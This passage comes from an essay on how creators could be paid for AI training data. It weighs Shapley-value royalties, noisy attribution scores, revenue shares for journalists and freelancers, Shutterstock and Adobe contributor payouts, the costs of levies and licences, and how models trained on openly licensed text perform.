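| B, C, A | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **3.5** | **3.5** | **3** |
| Loss if the company removes it | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Separate negotiations would produce roughly the bottom row. The company can tell A that it already has B and refuse to pay more than 1. For the same reason, the law professor James Grimmelmann told Leidig and Hyde, in *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, that "there is not an individual market" for licensing work to AI companies. If A and B negotiated together, they could point out that losing both would cost the company 7.

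News sites often rewrite each other's stories. Suppose AI answers based on the nursing-home investigation produce $12,000 for whoever supplied the story, and ten other sites have published rewrites that would serve the AI company equally well. If the company pays each site only what it would lose by removing that site's version, every site gets nothing, because the other ten versions remain. The Shapley value gives each site about $1,090, so the newspaper that spent $40,000 on the investigation gets the same as a site that spent an hour rewriting it. Both rules measure what a text adds to an AI system, regardless of who found the facts.

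A scheme could instead give extra credit to whoever published first, using publication times and the links in rewritten versions of the story. That would work well for an exclusive investigation but badly for a press conference that thirty reporters attended.

### A royalty on each output

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed using the Shapley value to pay royalties. They measure the value of a group of works by how much more likely a model trained on them is to produce the output the customer chose than a model trained only on public-domain material. The scale is logarithmic. In base 10, if adding Monet's paintings makes a picture 100 times as likely, they have a value of 2, and if adding Picasso's makes it another 10 times as likely, they add 1. Each owner is paid in proportion to their Shapley value, and anyone whose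 value is negative gets nothing.

In one test, Wang and colleagues trained an image model on a large art collection that left out work by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They then trained it further on different combinations of the four painters' work. The painter whose style the picture imitated generally got the highest share. In a test with text, medical sources got most of the credit for a medical abstract, and the proceedings of the European Parliament got a negative score.

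The formula always distributes the whole payment, even when no one's work contributed much to the output. Wang and colleagues asked a model trained on the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google for a Coca-Cola logo. The four brands got nearly equal shares, which the researchers consider sensible because it favours no one. But the four companies would still be paid for a picture that owed little to any of them. A better rule would pay them less in total, but it would require knowing what the output would have earned without their works.

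Each extra owner doubles the number of combinations, so four owners need 16 models and 20 need more than a million. Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners, and mention approximations that need less computation for larger groups. They also suggest calculating shares for a random sample of outputs and applying the average to the day's income.

Sampling can split the money unfairly if some outputs sell for more than others. Suppose 90 of every 100 pictures sell for 1 cent and depend on one photographer, while the other 10 sell for $1 and depend on another. A simple average gives the first photographer 90 per cent of the money, although the pictures that depend on the second brought in 92 per cent of it. The company can avoid this by giving expensive outputs more weight.

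An owner can also cheat by submitting copies of its own work. If A in the earlier example submits a second copy, its total Shapley value rises from 3.5 to about 4.3, while B's falls to about 2.7. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for later research. A collecting society could delete exact copies, but a publisher with several titles could get around this by having each one rewrite the same story.

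The developer needs a share too. Wang and colleagues suggest treating it as another participant, without whom the works earn nothing. In the example with A, B and C, it would keep about 5.8 of the 10. Its share would be half if the sources did not overlap and would grow with the overlap, so the rule favours a developer that trains on many similar works.

### Musicians and noisy scores

Paying royalties based on inaccurate attribution scores makes a musician's income vary for reasons unrelated to the music. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines when a fixed fee would be better. In the paper's model, a company that sells AI-generated music can offer each musician a fixed fee, a royalty or both. The royalty is a rate multiplied by the musician's attribution score and the company's revenue.

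Their formula for the royalty rate is:

rate = informativeness of the score ÷ the musician's dislike of risk

Informativeness is 0 if the score is pure noise and 1 if it tracks the true contribution perfectly. The rate cannot exceed 1. If risk aversion is 2, a value used in the paper's main results, a perfectly informative score gives a rate of 0.5, and a score with equal signal and noise gives 0.25. For the typical musician in the paper's data, the signal was about a twentieth as strong as the noise. That gives a rate of about 0.02, so almost all of that musician's pay would be a fixed fee.

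Zhang and colleagues got that measurement by training a music model further on the catalogues of 22 artists, then repeating the training 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. Over 200 generated pieces, they compared the true effect of leaving out each artist with the estimates from two attribution methods. At most one of the 22 artists had an attribution score accurate enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee. In a second experiment, with 100 artists and a model that generates melodies and harmonies instead of sound, no artist had a score that accurate.

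The two methods in the first experiment ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly a thousand. Several artists got a positive score from one method and a negative score from the other. A company could therefore choose the method that paid a particular musician less. Zhang and colleagues want someone independent, such as a collecting society or an auditor, to oversee the scores.

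These results are good evidence against paying musicians based on today's scores, but they don't show that fixed fees are generous. The fee in the model only has to match what the musician would earn by refusing, and that amount falls as AI music takes over the market. A company in the model that cares only about profit also has no reason to pay royalties, even with perfect scores. Royalties appear because Zhang and colleagues add the aim that pay should follow contribution. The results also don't count against giving every musician a set percentage of revenue, which needs no scores.

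The experiments also define an artist's true contribution as the effect of leaving that artist out. This rule gave A and B only 1 each, and it will make an artist who sounds like many others seem to have contributed almost nothing.

### Pictures that no single artist explains

*Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, *Nature Communications*, August 2026) suggests that better measurement will not solve this. The paper concerns the kind of model that makes most AI images. To avoid repeated retraining, Dai and Gifford built each model from separate parts and trained each part on a different selection of the pictures. To remove an artist, they switched off every part trained on that artist's work. They had chosen the selections so that the remaining parts were guaranteed to have been trained on everyone else's.

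They then generated the same picture again and measured how much it could change when they removed any one contributor. Across 24 models, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the change shrank as the training set grew, whether they removed a single image, every photograph of one person or every work by one artist. For one picture from a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match in the training data was an eighteenth-century landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged.

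An artist who sues over one generated picture would therefore find it hard to prove that the picture depended on their work. Dai and Gifford point out that a company could exploit this by generating pictures until it found one that didn't depend on any particular artist's work.

Commercial models train on up to about a billion images, far more than the models in these experiments, so the conclusion about commercial models is an extrapolation. The trend makes it plausible, though only two of the 24 models treated each artist's work as a unit. Larger models can still memorise images. Dai and Gifford cite earlier research in which a commercial-scale model produced near copies of training images about once in a million attempts.

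Their test removes one contributor at a time, so it does not show that artists as a group contributed little. If 10,000 landscape painters taught a model what a hillside looks like, removing any one of them would have no effect, but removing all 10,000 would. This is A and B's problem on a much larger scale. It weakens the case for a royalty on each picture but not the case for paying into a common fund.

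### Rules that need less measurement

A fund can divide money without tracing AI outputs back to particular works. Suppose it has $100,000 for 1,000 photographers who supplied a total of one million pictures. Equal shares would pay each of them $100, including someone who uploaded three snapshots. Payment by volume would give a photographer with 50,000 pictures $5,000, regardless of quality, and would reward people for uploading forty pictures of the same sunset.

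Zhang and colleagues warn that paying everyone on the same terms drives out musicians with distinctive styles, who tend to have better offers elsewhere. A fund could pay more for the kinds of work it lacks. Someone would have to judge which work is distinctive, but that may be easier than tracing a model's outputs back to the work it trained on.

Usage is a better basis for payment in retrieval, which leaves a record of the articles fetched. If a system used three articles to answer a question, the developer could calculate Shapley values by answering the question with each of the eight possible combinations. This requires generating eight answers instead of doing eight training runs, and doing it for one question in a thousand would cost very little. The newspaper would still have to share the credit with sites that had rewritten its story.

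### What staff journalists get

These rules don't help a reporter whose employer owns the copyright and keeps the money, and no general rule requires American newspapers to share licence fees. *In France, AI profits go to reporters*, a September 2025 newsletter from the NewsGuild, the American journalists' union, says members had won AI protections in 43 contracts, including on job losses, labels for AI-generated content and ethics committees. The union says companies refused to share licensing revenue or even give basic details of their deals.

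The union at the *New York Times* has asked for a share of the income from licensing its members' work for AI training, according to an interview published by the NewsGuild. A union negotiator told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that management rejected or changed most of the union's AI proposals in a session on 27 April. If 2,000 staff equally shared a quarter of the $20 to 25 million a year the *Times* reportedly gets from Amazon, each would get about $2,500 to $3,100 a year.

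A union may reasonably care more about job protections and raises than about licensing payments. Journalists at *Time* ratified a contract in May 2026 that includes protections against job losses from AI and raises of 8.75 to 11 per cent over three years, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY–represented journalists at TIME win new contract* (2026). On a salary of $80,000, the smaller raise is worth $7,000 a year by the end of the three years, more than twice the hypothetical payment at the *Times*.

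French journalists share in AI income. France's law on press publishers' rights entitles them to an "appropriate and fair" part of what platforms pay, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. The law leaves the amount to negotiation, and unions have used it to get agreements that cover AI deals. *Le Monde* passes on 25 per cent of its AI licensing revenue to staff, according to the NewsGuild. Other French publishers pay journalists a percentage or a fixed sum of several hundred euros a year, according to *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists*, Briefly's digest of a Nieman Lab report.

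In March 2026 the National Assembly passed a bill to strengthen the law, mainly by making platforms disclose more, according to Szczepanski's *Neighboring rights for the press* (2026). The Assembly dropped an amendment that would have guaranteed journalists at least 25 per cent. According to Senthor's *Neighboring Rights*, the bill's sponsor, Erwan Balanant, argued that publications' situations differ too much for one threshold, and an opponent replied that without one, each newsroom would have to negotiate alone from a weak position.

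A publisher with 2 million euros of AI income and 500 journalists would pay each of them 1,000 euros at *Le Monde*'s rate and 2,800 euros at a rate of 70 per cent. The NewsGuild says it supported the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act only once the bill directed 70 per cent of licensing revenue to journalists.

Eleonora Rosati, a law professor in Stockholm, told Leidig and Hyde that journalists elsewhere in the EU are also entitled to part of what publishers earn from the press publishers' right. In *The journalists' share*, Furgal (2024) observes that the press sector usually argues for payment to media organisations, not individual journalists. *Remuneration for AI Training* similarly warns that income from training would go to companies with large archives, and that individual journalists might not get an appropriate share.

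### What freelancers get

Freelancers can keep their copyright, but many sign it away. In a 2024 British survey, 47 per cent of freelance journalists had let publishers take over their copyright, and 40 per cent had worked without a contract, according to PR Newswire. The Reuters Institute notes that the sample of almost 500 was not representative. A society that collects licence fees for writers ran the survey with the National Union of Journalists, and both have an interest in showing that freelancers are missing out.

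The survey asked about earlier licences between publishers and online platforms, so it is only a rough guide to what AI deals might bring. CREATe (2024), a research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that only 7 per cent of respondents who were mainly journalists had ever received anything from these licences. The figure for all respondents was 8 per cent, and Press Gazette reports that those who were paid averaged about £500 a year. Averaged over everyone surveyed, that is about £40 each a year. The median income of those who were mainly journalists was £17,500.

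Some publishers are also changing contracts to take more rights. The *Wall Street Journal* introduced a contract that makes it the legal author of photographs it commissions from freelancers, according to CJR. The *Journal* said the change was essential to protect its online archive, but a photographer who signs would have no copyright to license to an AI company. Trade book authors did better in the *Bartz* settlement, which gives them half the payment by default.

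Collecting societies can pay freelancers directly, but they first deduct their costs, which average about 10 per cent in Peukert's European sample. Some also set money aside for pensions or cultural projects. Suppose a developer pays 1,000 euros to use a freelancer's article. A society that deducted 10 per cent and split the rest equally between publisher and writer would pay the writer 450 euros, 50 less than if it deducted nothing. If the writer had signed over the copyright and the developer paid the publisher directly, the writer might get nothing.

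### What platforms pay contributors

Of the 73 data deals that Jia and colleagues examined, six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and only one of those had a published amount, $2,500. Reddit paid nothing to the users whose posts it had licensed for $203 million.

Shutterstock is the clearest example of a company that shares data-licensing revenue with its contributors. Under rules last updated in October 2024, it pays them an average of 20 per cent of that revenue, split according to how much of each person's content is in the datasets it sells. It began exploring the business in 2021 and has let contributors opt out since January 2023, but only from future datasets. Contributors see a sum in their accounts from time to time, but not which pictures earned it, so they cannot check the calculation.

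Shutterstock's payments to contributors for AI training have been tiny. The photographer Robert Kneschke surveyed other contributors in 2023 and found a median payment of $0.0069 per image, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023). The median portfolio held 2,112 images, so a photographer with the median rate and portfolio would have received about $15. The highest rate among respondents was $0.0378 per image, or about $56 for 1,480 images. Respondents chose whether to answer, so they may not be representative. Payments may also be higher today because Shutterstock has sold more data since.

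Payments would be small even on more generous terms. If Shutterstock had paid contributors everything it received instead of a fifth, the photographer who got $15 would have got about $75. The company has so many pictures that even a large contract comes to very little for each one. The 1 per cent levy on AI revenue in the earlier example would pay more, at $180 a year.

Since June 2023 Shutterstock has also accepted pictures for data licensing alone, including some it considers unsuitable for its ordinary customers. Some contributors can now supply only training data, like the weaker creator in Luo and colleagues' model. That creator, however, shares the AI income with only one other person.

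Adobe trains its Firefly image generator on pictures from its own stock library. It pays contributors a bonus and does not let them opt out of the training. Contributors normally need $25 in their accounts to withdraw money. From 17 September to 17 December 2026, Adobe lowered that minimum to $1 for people who had received a Firefly bonus, which suggests some bonuses were otherwise too small to withdraw.

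## What payment would cost AI developers, and who could afford it

Even when each payment is too small for a photographer to withdraw, a company that owes millions of people can face a large bill. The Justice Department argues that only the largest developers might be able to pay it, and EFF fears that the lawsuits could leave AI to companies "with deep pockets". Those concerns could be justified if developers paid a fixed price per work, but not if they paid a share of their revenue.

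### Old text and new text

The largest estimate of the bill comes from Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. They calculated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They deliberately assumed a low price, with people writing 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, so a 70,000-word novel would cost $150. Even so, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The bill exceeded a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten companies they checked, and all of annual revenue for three.

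By the same method, the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3 would cost about $24 billion to write, assuming a token is three-quarters of a word. But that text already exists, so developers only need to pay its owners enough to make them willing to sell, which could be far less than the cost of writing it again. The estimate is therefore better evidence of what writers deserve than of what licences would cost.

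Someone still has to write new text. If 18 per cent of the $24 billion stock went out of date each year, the rate used for creative work in Peukert's simulation, replacing it would cost about $4.3 billion a year. Every developer can train on the same new text, so five developers sharing the cost equally would pay about $870 million each. The real figure would be higher, because careful writing costs far more than $3.85 an hour. Encyclopaedia Britannica spent $32 million on its fifteenth edition, about 400 times what Kandpal and Raffel's method gives for 40 million words. But readers and advertisers already pay for much of the new writing.

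### The cost of making deals

A licence fee moves money from a developer to a publisher. Finding the publisher, agreeing terms and checking compliance also cost money, but neither party receives it. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, told the British government that these costs would often exceed the value a single work adds to a model.

Developers also pay to find out which data they may use. One practitioner interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) said that a project can halt because nobody can tell which data is lawful to use. Another worried that a model may still predict facts about a person after the developer has deleted that person's data.

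Developers who use only free material still have to check that it is really free to use. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They checked the 1,000 largest web domains and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand, and they rejected several collections because people often post other people's work under licences they have no right to grant.

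Checking a dataset costs a small company about as much as a large one, so it is a heavier burden for small companies even when the licensing fee is zero. A public register of owners and their licensing terms would probably help start-ups more than a lower fee.

### Eight days of revenue or thirty years

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* case. In a securities filing, it reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the settlement equals about eight days of revenue. The company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and paying the settlement all at once would have raised the loss to about $2.1 billion. That is a serious expense, but the company could evidently bear it. A start-up with annual revenue of $50 million would need thirty years of revenue to pay the same amount.

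That payment was for piracy and covered only some of the books. Paying about $3,100 for each of the 7 million files that Anthropic downloaded, including duplicates, would have cost about $22 billion, or nearly four months of revenue.

The table compares ways of charging a company that earns $68 billion a year, Anthropic's third-quarter rate, with the same charges for the start-up:

| Charge | Company earning $68 billion | Start-up earning $50 million |
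|---|---|---|
| $3,100 a book for 482,460 books | 2.2% of a year's revenue | 30 years' revenue |
| $10 a book for the same books | 0.007% of a year's revenue | About 10% of a year's revenue |
| Levy of 1% on revenue | $680 million a year | $500,000 a year |
| Levy of 1% on revenue above $100 million | $679 million a year | Nothing |

Even a low fixed price takes a larger share of a start-up's revenue than of a large company's. A levy takes the same share from both, and a company with no sales owes nothing. Exempting the first $100 million of revenue would protect small firms and barely reduce the fund. Lawmakers should apply this exemption to every company. If it covered only companies below $100 million, a firm whose revenue grew from $99 million to $101 million would go from owing nothing to owing about $1 million.

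The levy's drawback is that a developer that trained almost entirely on public-domain books would pay the same rate as one that copied every newspaper it could find. It therefore gives developers no reason to be selective about what they use.

Many start-ups would not pay for training data directly, because they build on another company's model. If the supplier passed on a 1 per cent levy in full, a start-up that spends $1 million a year on AI would pay another $10,000.

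### Training without the protected work

A developer could also do without material it would have to pay for. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* with small models of 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. One model's data excluded every site that had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025, which removed 8 per cent of the text. This model averaged 42.8 per cent on ten standard tests, against 42.5 per cent for a model trained on unfiltered data. Its lead came from a single test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the unrestricted model is ahead by about 0.3 points, so the two perform about equally well.

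A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, scored 42.6. Excluding the publishers' sites did not remove all their stories. Long passages matching *New York Times* articles still appeared in 0.27 per cent of the documents, down from 0.35 per cent, often because other sites had republished them. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can respect opt-outs with little loss in performance while copies remain available elsewhere, but not what would happen if the developer needed permission for the copies as well. Fan and colleagues did find a loss on medical questions when they excluded major medical publishers.

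Protected work seems to matter more in a language with less text. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compared Norwegian models of 7 billion parameters for a government study of how to compensate authors. Adding protected books and newspapers raised performance by 6.73 per cent on average. Newspapers alone raised it by 6.37 per cent, although that model also trained for longer than its comparison model. Fiction lowered performance by 1.40 per cent, but the tests hardly measured creative writing.

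The gain nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English. Mistral may have been trained on so much text that more added little. It may also have been trained on similar protected work, in which case the comparison does not show how well a model would perform without such work. De la Rosa and colleagues could not tell, because Mistral does not publish its training data.

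### Models built on open text

Kandpal and colleagues used the Common Pile to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They roughly matched Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size and similar training budgets. That was an encouraging result in June 2025, but the Llama models dated from 2023, and Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, was already well ahead. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Open text also includes few personal blogs and little about hobbies or sport, which may be why Comma did poorly on questions about everyday life.

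A newer comparison, *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025), holds the model design and the amount of text constant. It uses models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens from a different dataset. The scores below are averages out of 1. The last column leaves out two tests that seem to reward text written as instructions or worked reasoning.

| Training text | All eleven tests | Nine tests |
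|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu: web pages chosen for educational value, whatever their copyright status | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| MixtureVitae: mostly permissively licensed text, plus text written by AI | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Comma: public-domain and openly licensed text | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Common Corpus, English part: public-domain and openly licensed text | 0.47 | 0.53 |

*MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a permissive dataset that beats Comma's at this scale, though most of the dataset's gain comes from the two tests that the last column leaves out. It also includes synthetic text, which raises an unsettled question in copyright law. If the AI that wrote the text learned from unlicensed books, a developer that trains on it benefits from those books without copying them. Kandpal and colleagues left out synthetic text for this reason.

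The gap between FineWeb-Edu and Comma is 0.07. Nezhurina and colleagues found an equally large gap between two datasets of mixed or unspecified copyright status when they trained on 1 trillion tokens of each, so careful selection can matter as much as licensing. They also warn against using small models to predict how large ones will perform. MixtureVitae ranked eighth of nine datasets in their smallest model and fourth in their largest.

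The biggest models in this group come from Swiss public institutions. *Apertus* (2025) reports training on 15 trillion tokens and applying recent opt-outs to pages crawled earlier. An October 2026 update by Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, improved on nearly every test. The 8-billion-parameter version followed instructions better than every model it was compared with, including some from companies that do not disclose their data. The 70-billion-parameter version still trails the strongest models with downloadable weights on most measures. Apertus uses web pages whose owners have not objected, so it is better evidence about Europe's opt-out rule than about a rule that requires permission.

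Old text also has limits that filtering cannot fix. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931 so that it would know nothing of the modern world. A developer selling answers about this morning's news cannot accept that limit.

### What books add

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, studied commercial models instead of training their own. They took 12,916 books, about half of them in the pirated Books3 collection, and asked models to fill in a character's name missing from a passage. Books3 contains far more books from some publication years than from others, and they used this variation to separate its effect from that of a book's other qualities. Being in Books3 raised accuracy by 21 to 23 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and by 7 to 9 per cent for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama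 model, but had no detectable effect for the smaller Llama. The effect was greater for less popular books, which fewer websites discuss.

In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag objects that filling in names measures memory of a particular book and shows almost nothing about whether a model translates or summarises better. He is right about general ability. But someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure novel needs it to know that novel, so the result is good evidence that unusual books have some value of their own. The models tested are several generations old, and newer ones may differ.

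The evidence that books help models handle long documents is weaker. An appendix to *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models predicted text less well when their further training left out Books3. It suggests expert writing as the reason but does not test this.

Books matter most when a company wants to imitate a particular writer. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, models trained further on one author's works beat expert human writers on quality for 28 of 30 authors. The gain did not clearly depend on how much the author had written, so a price per word would poorly reflect the books' value.

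### When one company buys the archive

One fear is that licensing will leave AI development to a few firms. Peukert argues that a contract can shut out competitors even if it is not formally exclusive, for example by giving one buyer a volume discount or earlier access. That buyer attracts more users, earns more and can outbid its rivals again when the contract ends. Publishing may also become more concentrated, since small publishers cannot manage such negotiations.

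For training, this danger looks modest in English. If leaving out more than a thousand news publishers barely changes a small model's scores, a rival can probably manage without one publisher's archive. Large publishers also have reason to sell to more than one developer, as News Corp does. The danger is greater in medicine, in smaller languages, and in retrieval, where a chatbot without access to the only newspaper covering a town cannot answer questions about that town.

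Peukert proposes a blanket licence that any qualified developer could buy at a regulated price, with larger companies paying more. A flat fee of $5 million would be non-discriminatory, but it would still cost the start-up a tenth of its revenue. ICLE warns that forcing all owners into one pool could create a monopoly seller, which is a good reason to have a public body set the price.

Open Future's levy plan exempts research and open models, which protects universities and projects like Apertus but could also let companies avoid the levy. If a bank spends 2 million euros a year on access to a commercial model, a 1 per cent levy would raise 20,000 euros for the fund. If the bank ran an open model on its own computers instead, the fund would apparently get nothing. Few banks would switch to avoid a 1 per cent levy, but many might if the rate were 20 per cent.

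### Moving the copying abroad

A country that charges for copying on its territory gives developers a reason to copy elsewhere. Suppose a British company would owe 10 million pounds for licences at home, while renting computers in Singapore, where it would owe no licence fees, would add 1 million pounds to its costs. Training there would save it 9 million pounds, and its engineers could stay in London. Britain would keep most of the jobs, but publishers would lose the licence fees and the data centre business would go abroad.

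A charge on EU sales, like Open Future's, removes this incentive because companies would save nothing by moving their computers. It also wouldn't put European companies at a disadvantage abroad, because neither they nor their rivals would owe it on sales outside the EU. American firms that had to pay for copying at home would not have that protection.

The charge could still take a larger share of revenue from European companies. At a rate of 1 per cent of EU revenue, a European developer that earns 1 billion euros, 80 per cent of it in the EU, would pay 8 million, or 0.8 per cent of its total revenue. An American competitor that earns 50 billion, a tenth of it in the EU, would pay 50 million, or 0.1 per cent, leaving it a larger share of its revenue for research.

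A company could also stop selling in Europe, as Meta stopped carrying news in Canada. That would make little sense in response to a 1 per cent levy, because the company would lose all its European revenue to avoid losing a hundredth of it. A threat to leave would be more believable if lawmakers adopted anything like the royalty in Peukert's simulation, which takes about half of AI firms' sales.
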